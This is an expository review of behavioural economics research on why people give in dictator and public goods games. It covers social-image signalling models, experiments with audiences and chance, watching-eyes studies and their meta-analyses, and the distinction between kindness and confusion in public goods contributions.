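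### Why a taste for fairness alone stops short of half

In Forsythe and colleagues' $10 game, 17% of dictators gave $1, 13% gave $2, 29% gave $3, nobody gave $4 and 21% gave $5. Andreoni and Bernheim (2007) cite these figures in an earlier version of their paper, because a preference for fair outcomes does not easily produce them. In one of their examples, a dictator who gives away a share x of the money has

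utility = (1 − x) − t × (x − 1/2)²

The first term is the money the dictator keeps, and t is how much the dictator cares about fairness. Each extra cent given costs the dictator a cent. The gain in fairness is large when the gift is small, shrinks as the gift approaches half, and is zero at exactly half. A dictator who is about to give half can therefore take back one cent and lose almost nothing in fairness. The best gift is

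x = 1/2 − 1/(2t)

if t is above 1, and nothing otherwise. Out of $10, a dictator with a t of 2 gives $2.50, one with a t of 10 gives $4.50, and one with a t of 100 gives $4.95. Nobody gives $5.

People usually give whole dollars, so dictators with a t above 10 might round up to $5. But those with a t between about 3.3 and 10 would then round to $4, and nobody in Forsythe and colleagues' game gave $4. Rounding could explain this only if the population included people who care a great deal about fairness and people who care a little, but nobody in between.

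Fehr and Schmidt's formula produces equal splits because the first cent a dictator keeps beyond half hurts them as much as any later one. Andreoni and Bernheim find it awkward to rest the explanation on this kink. The formula also leaves out the audience, so it can't explain why dictators give less when the recipient won't know what they did.

### How the wish to look fair produces a cluster at half

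Andreoni and Bernheim's full model adds social image:

utility = F(money kept, social image) + t × G(x − 1/2)

F increases with both money and social image. G is smooth and highest when x is one half. Each dictator knows their own t, but the audience, which includes the recipient, has to infer it from the gift. The dictator's social image is the audience's estimate of t, for example the average t of the people who give that amount.

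When gifts are below half, a larger one is a credible sign of fairness. It costs everyone the same money, but fair-minded people mind less because it also reduces an inequality they dislike. People who care less about fairness still want the audience to think they are fairer than they are, so they are tempted to copy slightly larger gifts. To distinguish themselves, fairer people give more than they would if the audience could see their t directly.

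Giving more signals fairness only up to half. Beyond that point, each extra dollar creates inequality in the recipient's favor, which fair-minded people mind most. Giving $6 out of $10 therefore doesn't prove that a dictator is fair. The fairest dictators can't distinguish themselves by giving more than half, so they all give exactly half.

To illustrate the size of these effects, suppose that t is spread evenly between 0 and 4 in the population, and that social image adds 0.1 times the audience's estimate of t to the simple formula above. Solving the model with these invented numbers gives the following gifts out of $10.

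| Dictator's t | Gift if the audience could see t | Gift if the audience has to infer t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $0 | $0.67 |
| 1 | $0 | $1.82 |
| 1.5 | $1.67 | $3.13 |
| 2 | $2.50 | $5 |
| 4 | $3.75 | $5 |

Everyone with a t above about 1.62, about 60% of the population, gives half. The others give between nothing and $3.39, so nobody gives an amount between $3.39 and $5.

The gap exists because a gift just below half saves very little money but badly hurts the dictator's image. The audience estimates that people who give $5 have the average t of that group, about 2.81. A dictator who gave $4.90 would keep another 10 cents, but the audience would estimate a t of only 1.62. In this example, that drop is as bad as losing $1.19.

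This last step depends on how the audience interprets a gift that nobody normally gives. Like most signalling models, this one has many equilibria, including some in which a few people give more than half. Andreoni and Bernheim rule these out with a standard assumption, the D1 criterion, under which the audience attributes an unexpected gift to the type of person who would choose it under the widest range of audience reactions. They acknowledge that experiments on other signalling games have cast doubt on such assumptions.

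The cluster at half appears only if some dictators care enough about fairness. In the example, if nobody had a t above about 2.73, everyone would give a different amount. The cluster also grows when dictators care more about their image, which fits the finding that dictators often give less when they have more privacy.

Dictators who leave the game also fit the model, because a recipient who never hears of the game has no reason to think worse of them than of anyone else. In the example, a dictator with a t of 0 who stays and keeps $10 has the worst possible image, but would value leaving with $9 and an average image at $11.

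The model can also explain List's finding that dictators give less when they can take money. If the most selfish people take as much as they can, someone who neither gives nor takes already stands apart from them. Fair-minded people can then distinguish themselves by giving less, and fewer of them choose the equal split.

### Hiding a selfish choice behind chance

To test the model, Andreoni and Bernheim changed the game so that chance sometimes replaces the dictator's choice with a fixed transfer. Everyone knows the probability and the amount, but the recipient can't tell whether the dictator chose the transfer.

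If the fixed transfer is $0, a recipient who gets nothing may have been unlucky, so giving nothing hurts the dictator's image less. The model therefore predicts a second cluster at $0, which grows as chance becomes more likely to decide, while the cluster at half shrinks. If the fixed transfer is $1, the second cluster should form at $1, because only a $1 transfer could then be due to chance. Dictators who care only about the money and its fair division should ignore both the probability and the fixed amount.

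The participants were 120 students from undergraduate economics courses at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each pair had $20 to divide. The fixed transfer was $0 for 30 pairs and $1 for the other 29 pairs that completed the experiment. Each dictator made decisions for four different probabilities that chance would decide instead (0, 25%, 50% and 75%). At the end, the experimenters publicly identified the dictators and recipients and announced what each recipient got, to make social image matter as much as possible.

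In a pilot, dictators who knew that chance would favour them tried to compensate by giving more when they could choose. The experimenters therefore made the chance transfers favour neither player. In the $1 version, chance transferred either $1 or $19 with equal probability, and in the $0 version either nothing or the whole $20. They also asked dictators to choose only after telling them that the choice would count.

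The recipient was left quite uncertain about whether the dictator was responsible. If 30% of dictators in the $0 version give nothing regardless of the probability, a recipient who gets nothing can put the chance that the dictator was not responsible at 36%, 63% or 83% when the probability is 25%, 50% or 75%, respectively.

| Dictator gave | $0 version, dictator always decides | $1 version, dictator always decides | $1 version, chance decides 75% of the time |
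|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30% | 17% | 10% |
| $1 | 0% | 3% | 48% |
| $10 | 57% | 69% | 34% |

In the $1 version, the number of dictators who gave $1 rose from 1 to 14 out of 29 as chance became more likely to decide the outcome, and the number who split equally fell from 20 to 10. In the $0 version, equal splits also became less common, but dictators gave $0 more often instead, as predicted, and nobody gave $1 at any probability. This difference between the versions is strong evidence for the model, because a selfish dictator who doesn't care about image has no reason to give $1 instead of nothing.

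With the two versions pooled, the clusters at the fixed amounts grew significantly when the probability that chance would decide rose from 0 to 25% and again when it rose to 50%, but not when it rose to 75%. The cluster at half shrank significantly at the first increase, with weaker evidence of a further drop at the second. Most individual dictators also fit the model. As the probability rose, only 7 of the 59 (12%) changed their gifts in a direction the model rules out. Dictators gave more than half in only 5 of 273 choices, two of them made by a dictator who alternated between $1 and $19 to give her partner an equal opportunity.

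Dictators may also have taken the fixed transfer of $1 as a hint that $1 was an acceptable gift, but such a hint would not obviously become stronger as the probability rose. It is harder to rule out that dictators guessed the purpose of the experiment, since each faced all four probabilities. Andreoni and Bernheim do not regard such pressures as a flaw, because people feel similar pressures from an audience outside the laboratory.

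### Social image and self-image

Dictators knew before choosing that their choice would count, so those who gave $1 could not believe that chance was responsible and could only hope that others would. The move from $10 to $1 is therefore evidence of concern for social image, not self-image. The experiment does not show why 34% still gave half when chance decided 75% of the time. They may have cared about fairness or their self-image, or they may have wanted to give an amount that chance could not have produced.

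Zachary Grossman tried to measure both self-image and social image concerns in *Self-Signaling Versus Social-Signaling in Giving* (2015). He also varied the probability that a dictator's choice would count. As this probability falls, a generous choice costs less on average, but the dictator can privately take just as much credit for it, so people who care about their self-image should choose larger gifts. The effect of social image depends on what an observer can see. If the observer sees only the outcome, for example, a dictator can give less and the observer may attribute the result to chance. Grossman found little evidence of self-image concerns but stronger evidence of social image concerns, especially after he excluded participants who were probably selfish.

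Self-image seems to matter more when people can avoid information. In Grossman and van der Weele's experiments with hidden payoffs, many people looked at the other person's payoff once ignorance was no longer an excuse, and some paid to stay ignorant. People who simply didn't care about that payoff would have had no reason to do either. The researchers conclude that people avoid inconvenient facts to keep a good opinion of themselves.

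*Actions and the Self* (2021) compares the two ways of protecting self-image in one experiment. Participants could return some of the money they had received from another player, and the probability that their choice would count varied. About twice as many people used the circumstances as an excuse to return less as seemed to return more in order to see themselves as generous. In some experiments, people who care about their self-image may therefore look less generous than others because they use the available excuses.

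Birke's dissertation, *Essays in Behavioral Economics*, tests for signalling in a task that has no natural stopping point comparable to the equal split. Online participants could transcribe up to 38 pieces of text, each of which earned 8 cents for charity. Some could also earn a personal bonus of 40 cents by completing at least 15. The bonus gives people who want to look generous a reason to go just beyond 15, because stopping there looks like working for the bonus. It gives no such reason to people who work for the bonus, for the charity or to follow a norm.

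Half of the participants also made a badge showing their photograph, their number of tasks and their earnings. At least one other participant saw each badge and judged how generous its maker was.

| | Completed 15 or more, no bonus | Completed 15 or more, bonus | Completed 17 or more, no bonus | Completed 17 or more, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 19.8% | 51.7% | 18.3% | 22.2% |
| Visible to others | 22.1% | 54.9% | 21.0% | 30.4% |

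When others could see the badge, the bonus led 32.8% of participants to complete 15 tasks when they otherwise would not have. It also raised the share completing 17 or more by 9.4 points, and at most 1.1 of those points could come from people who would have stopped at 15 or 16 without a bonus. Birke concludes that at least a quarter of those who responded to the bonus did two or more tasks beyond 15 as a signal. The same calculation gives about 8% when effort was private and participants could signal only to themselves or the experimenter.

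Both figures are minimums, since some people may have wanted to signal but not enough to do two more tasks. Even so, most of those who responded to the bonus stopped at 15 or 16, although the pure signalling model predicts that nobody would stop exactly at the threshold. Social image changed the behaviour of a substantial minority and had a larger effect than self-image.

### Social image and expected treatment later

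Dictators may also want to look fair because they expect others to treat them better afterwards. Andreoni and Bernheim did not try to separate this motive from a wish for approval. Their dictators were students at one university, and the experimenters identified them in front of the others, so a dictator who gave nothing might have worried about meeting the recipient in class. The model works the same way for both motives, because it only requires that dictators value a better image.

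*Face-saving or fair-minded* (Cappelen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2013) kept the audience but ensured that no one could treat a dictator differently afterwards, because neither the recipients nor the experimenters could link a choice to a person. The 200 dictators, students at the Norwegian School of Economics, worked on a task for 15 minutes and then divided 200 kroner (about $35). Some recipients got a letter that described the game and the dictator's decision. Others got only the money, with a note that it came from an experiment at the school, and heard nothing if the gift was zero.

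There were also three types of recipient: a student who had done no work, a student who had done the same work as the dictator (so each had earned 100 of the 200 kroner), and a client of a small-loans organisation in Tanzania. The table shows the average share that dictators gave.

| Recipient | Recipient learns nothing about the game | Recipient gets the full letter |
|---|---|---|
| Student who had done no work | 11.6% | 11.4% |
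| Student who had done the same work | 21.0% | 29.3% |
| Loan client in Tanzania | 43.3% | 60.2% |

The letter raised gifts by 8 points for the student who had worked and by 17 points for the Tanzanian client. These dictators could not expect to benefit from the recipient's good opinion, since the recipient would never know who they were. The evidence is only suggestive. Over the last two rows together, the letter's effect was not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.053), and the evidence that it differed from the first row, where the letter had no effect, was weaker still (p = 0.12).

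After dividing the money, the dictators could change whether the recipient got the letter. If they did, they could also revise their gift. Of those whose recipient was due to get the letter, 43% withheld it. These dictators had given 22% of the money on average, compared with 41% for those who let the letter go out. Of those whose recipient was due to learn nothing, 45% chose to send the letter. They had given more than the rest (30% against 20%), but not significantly so. Dictators thus tended to hide small gifts and reveal larger ones. Few revised their gifts, even after hiding them. Many said that people should stand by their decisions, so the first choice may have anchored the second.

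An audience does not always have this effect. In *When a Nudge Backfires*, Bolton, Dimant and Schmidt (2019) gave a dictator and a charity 100 units each (€10), and the dictator could give to the charity or take from it. The choice was seen by nobody else, by a passive participant, or by a participant who could reward the dictator afterwards. Dictators were more generous only when the observer could reward them. A passive observer had little effect in the laboratory and made dictators significantly more selfish in a larger online experiment.

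Bolton, Dimant and Schmidt's observers saw only an anonymous choice and did not gain or lose by it. Andreoni and Bernheim's dictators faced an audience that knew who they were, and in the Norwegian experiment the recipient read the letter. Either difference could explain why the passive observer did not make dictators more generous. Bolton, Dimant and Schmidt argue that dictators chose more selfishly when watched because they then minded having less than others more. Drawing attention to what other people do made dictators more generous, and more so when a participant was watching. This suggests that an audience makes people more generous only if they have a clear idea of what it expects.

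### Earned money and gifts of nothing

Andreoni and Bernheim's model assumes that both players consider an equal split fair. This is plausible when the experimenter hands out the money, but not when the dictator has earned it. Nearly all of Cherry and colleagues' dictators kept everything when they had earned a large sum, and the model does not explain why the idea of a fair division changed. It can take a different fair share as given, so if both players thought that the recipient deserved 40%, offers would cluster at 40%. But the model becomes more complicated if the players disagree about what is fair, as people often do about earned money.

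The Norwegian results fit this reading. Dictators who had earned all the money gave about 11% of it to a student who had not worked, whether or not the recipient got the letter. One explained that keeping the money was fair and that he or she had "no problem being open about it". A dictator who thinks the audience agrees does not need to give to look fair. In the other two rows, where there was a reason to share, dictators gave more if the recipient would know.

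Some dictators split the money equally even without an audience, though. When the recipient had done the same work but would learn nothing about the game, 27% of dictators split the money equally, compared with 9% when the recipient had not worked. Social image can't explain this increase, but the experiment does not show whether these dictators acted from self-image or from a direct preference for equal pay for equal work. When the recipient was in Tanzania and would also learn nothing, 27% of dictators gave everything, often because they thought that person needed the money more.

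The model also predicts too few dictators who give nothing. In the numerical example, only someone who does not care about fairness at all gives $0, and everyone else gives at least a little to look better. But in the $0 version of Andreoni and Bernheim's experiment, 30% of dictators gave nothing when chance played no part, which is a fairly typical share. To fit this result, the model needs an extra group of people who care about neither fairness nor what others think of them. The $1 version provides some evidence that such people exist. When chance decided 75% of the time, 10% of dictators still gave nothing, although giving $1 out of $20 would have hidden their selfishness.

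## Being observed: pictures of eyes, names and faces

Some dictators who give in secret may know that they are anonymous but still react to the many signs of other people in a laboratory as if somebody could see them. Haley and Fessler (2005), in *Nobody's watching?*, tested this by adding or removing such signs while keeping the players equally anonymous.

### Eyes on a computer screen

Haley and Fessler ran five versions of a dictator game in which students divided $10 with an anonymous fellow student. Some students chose on a computer whose desktop background showed a pair of stylised eyes. According to Sparks (2010), in *Subtle Cues and Economic Games*, the others saw meaningless text. Some students also wore earmuffs that blocked the sounds of people nearby.

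Almost twice as many students gave something when the screen showed eyes. The earmuffs seemed to reduce giving, but not significantly. *Moral Judgment*, a master's thesis that reviews these experiments (Northover, 2014), lists average gifts of $3.14 for the 77 students who saw eyes and $2.38 for the 47 who did not. The 95% confidence interval calculated from these figures runs from a drop of about 15 cents to a rise of about $1.70, so the evidence that eyes raised the average gift was weaker than the evidence that they led more people to give.

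If the effect is real, gifts in double-blind games are poor evidence that people are generous regardless of reputation, because a picture can produce some of that generosity. Other researchers soon repeated the experiment with different images and players, and some found that the effect depended on who was playing. One American study used three dots arranged like a face. A Japanese study showed dictators eye-like paintings and paired each dictator with a recipient from their own group or another group. The table gives the effects, in standard deviations, from Northover's thesis.

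| Dictators | Saw eyes or a face | Control group | Effect on the average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| American men | 24 | 27 | +0.76 |
| American women | 34 | 28 | −0.34 |
| Japanese students, recipient in own group | 38 | 31 | +0.44 |
| Japanese students, recipient in another group | 40 | 31 | −0.29 |

These groups are so small that chance alone could produce large differences between them. Sparks ran three experiments of his own with pictures of eyes or landscapes. The eyes never made people more generous, and in one experiment they made people significantly less generous.

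### More givers, but no larger gifts

Nettle, Harper and colleagues (2013), in *The watching eyes effect in the Dictator Game*, suggested that these mixed results came from combining two effects, since eyes might raise the share of people who give something without raising the average gift. They had 118 students at Newcastle University divide £5 in a curtained cubicle. Posters on the walls asked people not to eat or drink, with either a pair of eyes or the university's logo above the message.

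| | Eyes | Logo |
|---|---|---|
| Gave something | 80% | 63% |
| Gave more than half | 9% | 22% |
| Average gift | £1.58 | £1.54 |

The eyes significantly increased the share who gave, but the average amount given hardly changed because fewer people made very large gifts. Nettle and colleagues concluded that eyes may discourage extreme choices instead of making people more generous. A person being watched may want to avoid looking selfish or foolishly generous, or may follow the usual norm more closely. The students who saw eyes did not report feeling less anonymous, so any effect must have worked without their noticing.

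The researchers then pooled their data with those of six earlier studies, for a total of 887 participants. They found that 79% of those who saw eyes gave something, compared with 73% of the others (p = 0.04), while the average gift differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. But pooling participants this way can mislead. If a study with unusually generous people also had an unusually large eyes group, the pooled share of givers would be higher among those who saw eyes even if the eyes had no effect. Nettle and colleagues acknowledge that the seven studies differed a great deal; one took place online and another in the dark.

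### Two meta-analyses and a preregistered experiment

Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, tested both claims on more data. They ran one meta-analysis on the amount people gave (26 experiments, 2,732 participants) and another on the share who gave anything (27 experiments, 19,512 participants). Neither found a significant effect. Fradera (2016), in *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that “Big Brother” eyes boost generosity*, reports the estimates as 0.03 for the amount and 0.13 for the share. The second result is a problem for Nettle and colleagues, who had considered only the effect on the share of givers reliable.

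Northover had already found signs of publication bias in her thesis. These experiments are so quick and cheap to run that a researcher who finds nothing has little reason to write it up. She collected all the data for one of her own in less than a day. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, she also lists studies in which pictures of eyes affected only men, only people who were not angry, or only people who saw them briefly. Few researchers have replicated any of these findings. The meta-analyses did not test them, so some could still be real.

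Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021) followed with a preregistered experiment, reported in *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, for which they published their predictions and analysis plan in advance. They had 355 students at two Canadian universities divide 10 Canadian dollars in sessions of four to six people. One group saw a blank screen. A second saw stylised eyes just before choosing, because an earlier experiment had found that eyes lose their effect after a while. The third group chose in public. These students wore visible numbers and knew that the experimenter would end by showing everyone a board with each number and decision.

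Afterwards, the students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that someone was watching the amount they gave. The average was 2.7 with a blank screen, 2.4 with eyes and 3.6 in public. The public group felt more observed, but the group that saw eyes did not. The average gift was $4.06 across the experiment and did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.36). In public, 62% of the students gave half, the most that anyone usually gives, compared with 54% of the other two groups combined. This difference was not significant either.

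The result for eyes is strong evidence against a large effect, because the sample had a 95% chance of detecting one as big as two of the researchers had found in an earlier study. The result for public choices is less conclusive. More than half of the students gave $5 even in private, so many had little room to become more generous. Gifts also varied so much that the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a 50-cent rise, which is roughly the effect Engel estimated for making the dictator's identity public.

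Publicity might also affect only selfish people. The researchers had earlier answers from 189 of the students to hypothetical questions about dividing points. Those who had chosen the most points for themselves gave $3.09 in private and $3.62 in public. Those who had preferred equal divisions gave $4.26 in private and $4.46 in public. The pattern fits the idea, but the difference between the two types was not significant, and only 71 students were in the selfish group.

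*How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Wang, Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a later and broader meta-analysis, found a small positive effect of eyes across 216 results from 91 articles on all kinds of behaviour, including cheating and moral judgement. Eyes changed how much people did something by 0.12 standard deviations and multiplied the odds that they did it at all by about 1.26, which would raise a share of 50% to about 56%. The length of time that people saw the eyes made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that eyes work only briefly. In a dictator game in *Watching eyes effect* (Lv, Shen and colleagues, 2024), people who imagined eyes were no more altruistic than people who imagined flowers.

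### Eyes outside the laboratory

The best-known result on watching eyes comes from a university coffee room rather than a dictator game. Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006) reported that people put nearly three times as much money into an honesty box for drinks when a picture of eyes hung nearby as when the picture showed flowers. Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, accepts that the effect has not replicated reliably in economic games, but argues that this is weak evidence about the coffee room. People in an experiment know that a researcher is studying them, so a picture adds little, and many of them give anyway. In the coffee room, people did not know about the experiment, few others were around, and most paid little.

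Two supermarket experiments that Northover describes partly support the view that pictures of eyes have more effect when fewer people are around. Charity buckets with pictures of eyes collected 48% more than buckets with pictures of stars, and the difference was larger in quiet weeks. On recycling machines that let customers donate their refund, eyes made no difference overall but raised donations by 30% on quiet days. Oda (2019), in *Is the watching-eye effect a fluke?*, considers the number of people nearby the most important factor that could bias the results. However, in a field experiment on littering, eyes reduced littering only when more people were around.

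Nettle also writes that he knows of no failed replication under the conditions of the coffee room. But Rotella and colleagues list as a failed replication a field study of newspapers sold on trust, a very similar setting. In *No Support for the Watching Eyes Effect*, Manesi and Pollet dropped 540 letters in 13 Dutch neighbourhoods and found no support for the effect in any of three experiments on whether people would return them. In the meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, the type of experiment made no significant difference.

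In *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?*, Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019) combined 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that pictures of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35%. Such pictures may be better at preventing bad behaviour than at encouraging good behaviour. If so, dictator games are a poor test of their effect, because keeping money that the experimenter has handed out breaks no rule.

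### People who can really see the choice

Real observers have produced larger changes than pictures. Buchanan reports that when Frey and Bohnet let students from their introductory economics class identify one another, the students gave half of the endowment on average. In Bohnet and Frey's anonymous game, the average was 26%.

The difference has at least three possible causes. The first is observation, since the recipient could see who the dictator was. The students could also expect to meet again in class, so a selfish dictator might face consequences later. Finally, the dictator could see the recipient, and people may care more about someone whose face they have seen. Northover excluded experiments with photographs of the recipient from her meta-analysis for this last reason.

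In a 2004 public goods game, Andreoni and Petrie showed every player the names, photographs and contributions of the others, according to *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018). Rotella and colleagues cite the experiment as one in which people cooperated more when others could see them. But Bradley and colleagues class it among the studies in which other players could respond to a contribution later. Some of the extra cooperation may therefore have come from players trying to encourage others to contribute, rather than from being seen.

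In Wang and Camerer's *Allocators are more prosocial when affected agents can visually eavesdrop*, participants chose between two divisions of money, with all payoffs hidden until they clicked on them. In some cases, one of the recipients followed the clicks on a shared screen and could tell whether the participant had looked up the recipient's payoff. Participants were more generous when a recipient could watch. A shared screen takes away the excuse of not knowing the recipient's payoff, which dictators had in Dana, Weber and Kuang's game with hidden payoffs.

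### The pooled effect of observation

Bradley and colleagues combined 134 effects from 117 papers, with 788,164 participants. They distinguished three kinds of observability by what others learn about the player. The table gives the average correlation between being observed and behaving generously, which would be 0 if observation made no difference.

| Kind of observability | What others learn | Example | Effects | Correlation |
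|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | Nothing | Pictures of eyes | 49 | 0.10 |
| Pseudo | The behaviour, but not who the person is | The experimenter sees a choice next to an ID number | 20 | 0.17 |
| Overt | The behaviour and the person's identity | Andreoni and Petrie's game | 60 | 0.17 |

The three averages did not differ significantly. Over all 134 effects, the correlation was 0.141, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.106 to 0.175. The result for perceived observability is significant, unlike Northover and colleagues' results for eyes, partly because it covers other methods, such as having participants complete sentences that made them think about being in public or in private.

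Effects also differed between types of study. The numbers in brackets are the number of effects behind each average.

| Comparison | Correlation in the first type | Correlation in the second type |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated games or single games | 0.27 (25) | 0.11 (94) |
| Social dilemmas or bargaining games | 0.25 (26) | 0.12 (74) |
| Others can respond later or cannot | 0.25 (24) | 0.12 (110) |
| Laboratory or elsewhere | 0.17 (99) | 0.08 (35) |

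The correlation of 0.12 in bargaining games, which include the dictator game, corresponds to a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. With the usual spread of dictator gifts, that is 5 or 6 percentage points of the endowment, in line with Engel's estimate for identified dictators. The correlation of 0.25 in social dilemmas, such as public goods games, corresponds to about half a standard deviation.

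Each of the four comparisons is significant on its own. But the features tend to occur together, since experimenters often repeat public goods games, and repetition lets other players respond. When Bradley and colleagues put the significant features into one regression, only repetition still predicted a larger effect, and that result was barely significant (the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.003 to 0.276). The figures therefore do not show that observation matters more in a public goods game than in a dictator game when each is played once.

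The correlation was higher when bystanders were watching (0.35) than when other players were (0.15). This contradicted the theories behind the study. If people behave well in public to earn rewards, other players should matter more, because bystanders have no part in the game. Bradley and colleagues suggest that the bystanders' scrutiny was more intense. In one public goods experiment, for example, observers stood directly behind the players. However, only 12 effects involved bystanders, and passive observers did not make dictators more generous in Bolton, Dimant and Schmidt's experiments.

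The results also vary widely. About 99% of the variation between studies comes from real differences rather than chance, and the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.18. If they follow a bell curve around the average of 0.141, 95% of them lie between roughly −0.2 and 0.45, and being observed makes people less generous in about one setting in five. The average alone is therefore of little use for planning a new experiment. The data also don't represent the world well, because 80% of the studies come from Western industrialised countries. *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a wider sample, in which people gave more when they knew the harm their choices could do. The researchers linked this to guilt rather than worry about what others would think.

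Bradley and colleagues could include only experiments that compared observed people with a control group whose observability did not change. Many experiments on reputation lack such a group. In a game by Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck, for example, every player's decision to give or keep money was public in every round. Such experiments can show how players treat a partner with a good or bad record, but not how much the same players would have given in private.

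## Kindness or confusion in public goods games

Players in public goods games contribute even when nobody can see who gave what. Many economists explain this by conditional cooperation, which means that people contribute more if they expect or see others contributing more. Other researchers suspect that many players contribute because they don't realize that contributing costs them money, so their confusion looks the same as kindness in the results.

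### How contributions start and decline

In ten-round games, players usually contribute about half of their endowments at first and 15 to 25% by the last round, according to Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*. Contributions follow a similar path when the experimenter forms new groups at random every round, so players are not contributing only to influence partners they will meet again. Across 237 published games, contributions fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points per round, according to Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*.

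Players also contribute more when the marginal per capita return is higher, although the selfish choice is still to contribute nothing. Andreoni adds that they contribute more in larger groups, contrary to the usual intuition that people free ride more easily in a crowd.

Contributions that have declined over a series of rounds rise again if the experimenter unexpectedly announces a new series. This "restart effect" is hard to explain if players simply learn that contributing loses money, because they should still know this when the game restarts. But it doesn't prove that players are kind, since a selfish player may contribute early in a new series to encourage the others. The announcement of a talk, *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas*, attributes the effect to a mixture of self-interest and mistaken beliefs about the payoffs.

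### When inequality aversion can sustain full contribution

Fehr and Schmidt's inequality aversion formula gives an exact condition for full cooperation. It uses the average amount by which a player is ahead of or behind the other group members. If four players each contribute all 20 of their tokens, and each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to every player, each earns 32.

If player A holds back one token, A keeps that token but gets 0.4 less from the pot, and so earns 32.6. The other three also get 0.4 less and earn 31.6. A has gained 0.6 but is now ahead of everyone by exactly one token, which costs A the weight on being ahead, β. For any return m, A will therefore contribute everything if

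β ≥ 1 − m

β must be at least 0.6 when the return is 0.4, but only at least 0.25 when the return is 0.75. This is one reason to expect higher contributions when the return is higher.

Few random groups would meet the threshold of 0.6, because all four players need to reach it. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40% of people have a β of 0.6 and that everyone else has a lower one, so the chance that a random group meets the threshold is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%.

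One player who never contributes is enough to ruin cooperation for the rest. Suppose that D contributes nothing while A, B and C all contribute the same amount. If A takes back one token, A again gains 0.6. A also falls less far behind D, which is worth α/3, where α is the weight on being behind. But A moves ahead of B and C, which costs 2β/3. A will leave the token in the pot only if

2β/3 ≥ 0.6 + α/3

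Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, so β would have to be at least 1.8. They also assume that β is below 1, so no player meets the condition and the group contributes nothing.

In this model, players' contributions depend heavily on what they expect from others. Even four players with a high β may contribute nothing if each expects the others to contribute nothing, because a lone contributor loses money and falls behind. Still, according to the review *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), preferences over payoffs explain cooperation in games played once quite well, although they can't explain List's dictator games.

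### Asking for a contribution at every average

In 2001, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr used the strategy method to remove the role of expectations. Each player first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table stating how much they would contribute at each of the 21 possible averages of the other three players' contributions.

To give players a reason to answer honestly, the experimenters randomly picked one member of each group at the end. That member's table determined their contribution, and the other three made their ordinary contributions. For example, if the others had contributed 4, 10 and 13 tokens, the average was 9, and the selected player contributed the amount they had written in the row for 9. Any row could count, and no player had to guess what the others would do.

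About half of the players were conditional cooperators, who entered higher contributions when the other players' average contribution was higher. About a third were free riders, who entered zero in every row. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and found that, on average, 62% of players were conditional cooperators. Free riders typically make up 20 to 30%.

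These types can explain the decline even if no player is confused. Suppose that three players copy the average that their partners contributed in the previous round, while the fourth always contributes nothing. If the three start at 10 tokens, each one's partners average 6.7, so the three contribute 6.7 in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 3.0 in the fourth. All three would prefer to keep cooperating, but the free rider lowers the average that they copy.

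### Paying players by rank

Andreoni designed his 1995 experiment to estimate how much players contribute when they have no reason to be kind. Economics students played in groups of five, which changed every round, with 60 tokens per round and a return of 0.5. One version was the ordinary game, and the other paid students according to how their game earnings ranked within their group. In this rank version, the top earner got 95 cents and the others 87, 80, 73 and 65 cents.

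Players still earned the most by contributing nothing, but the group could no longer gain by cooperating because the total payout was fixed. Contributing only moved other players up the ranking. Andreoni therefore attributed any contributions in this version to confusion.

Telling people their rank might itself make them competitive, so Andreoni added a third version in which players saw their rank but earned money in the ordinary way. The table shows the average share of the endowment that players contributed.

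| Version | Round 1 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 56.0% | 26.5% | 44.1% |
| Players see their rank | 45.8% | 9.0% | 22.8% |
| Players earn money by rank | 32.7% | 5.4% | 12.6% |

Andreoni's estimates count decisions to contribute, whatever the amount. On average, he attributed 33% of these decisions to confusion and 43% to kindness, and 23% could be either. Confusion accounted for 81% of these decisions in the first round but only 14% in the last. Much of the later cooperation therefore came from kindness, and Andreoni suggested that contributions decline partly because kind players grow frustrated with the others.

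The uncertain part is larger if one counts tokens. Just showing players their rank cut contributions in the ordinary game by almost half (21.3 of 44.1 points), and the experiment does not show whether it did so by reducing kindness or by clearing up confusion. Andreoni also noted that his method may exaggerate confusion, because it counts players who contributed out of pure selflessness in the rank version as confused, and because payment by rank makes the game harder to understand.

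### Computers as partners

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, replaced some students' human partners with computers. Twenty students at the University of Arizona played ten rounds in ordinary groups of four, with 50 tokens per round and a return of 0.5. Another 32 students each played with three computers. Before every round, these students learned how much the computers would contribute in total, and the instructions said that their own choices could not affect this amount.

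Players with computer partners cannot help anyone by contributing, except perhaps by saving the experimenter money. Yet they still contributed 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% in the human groups. Houser and Kurzban concluded that confusion accounted for 54% of the contributions in the human groups.

Contributions to computers fell from 46% in the first round to 14% in the last, while contributions to people fell only from 62% to 51%. Houser and Kurzban inferred that reduced confusion could explain the whole decline in the human groups. Their inference assumes that confusion falls equally fast in both versions, although they admit that the incentives may be easier to see when the partners are computers. The study also had only five human groups, and their contributions fell much less than usual.

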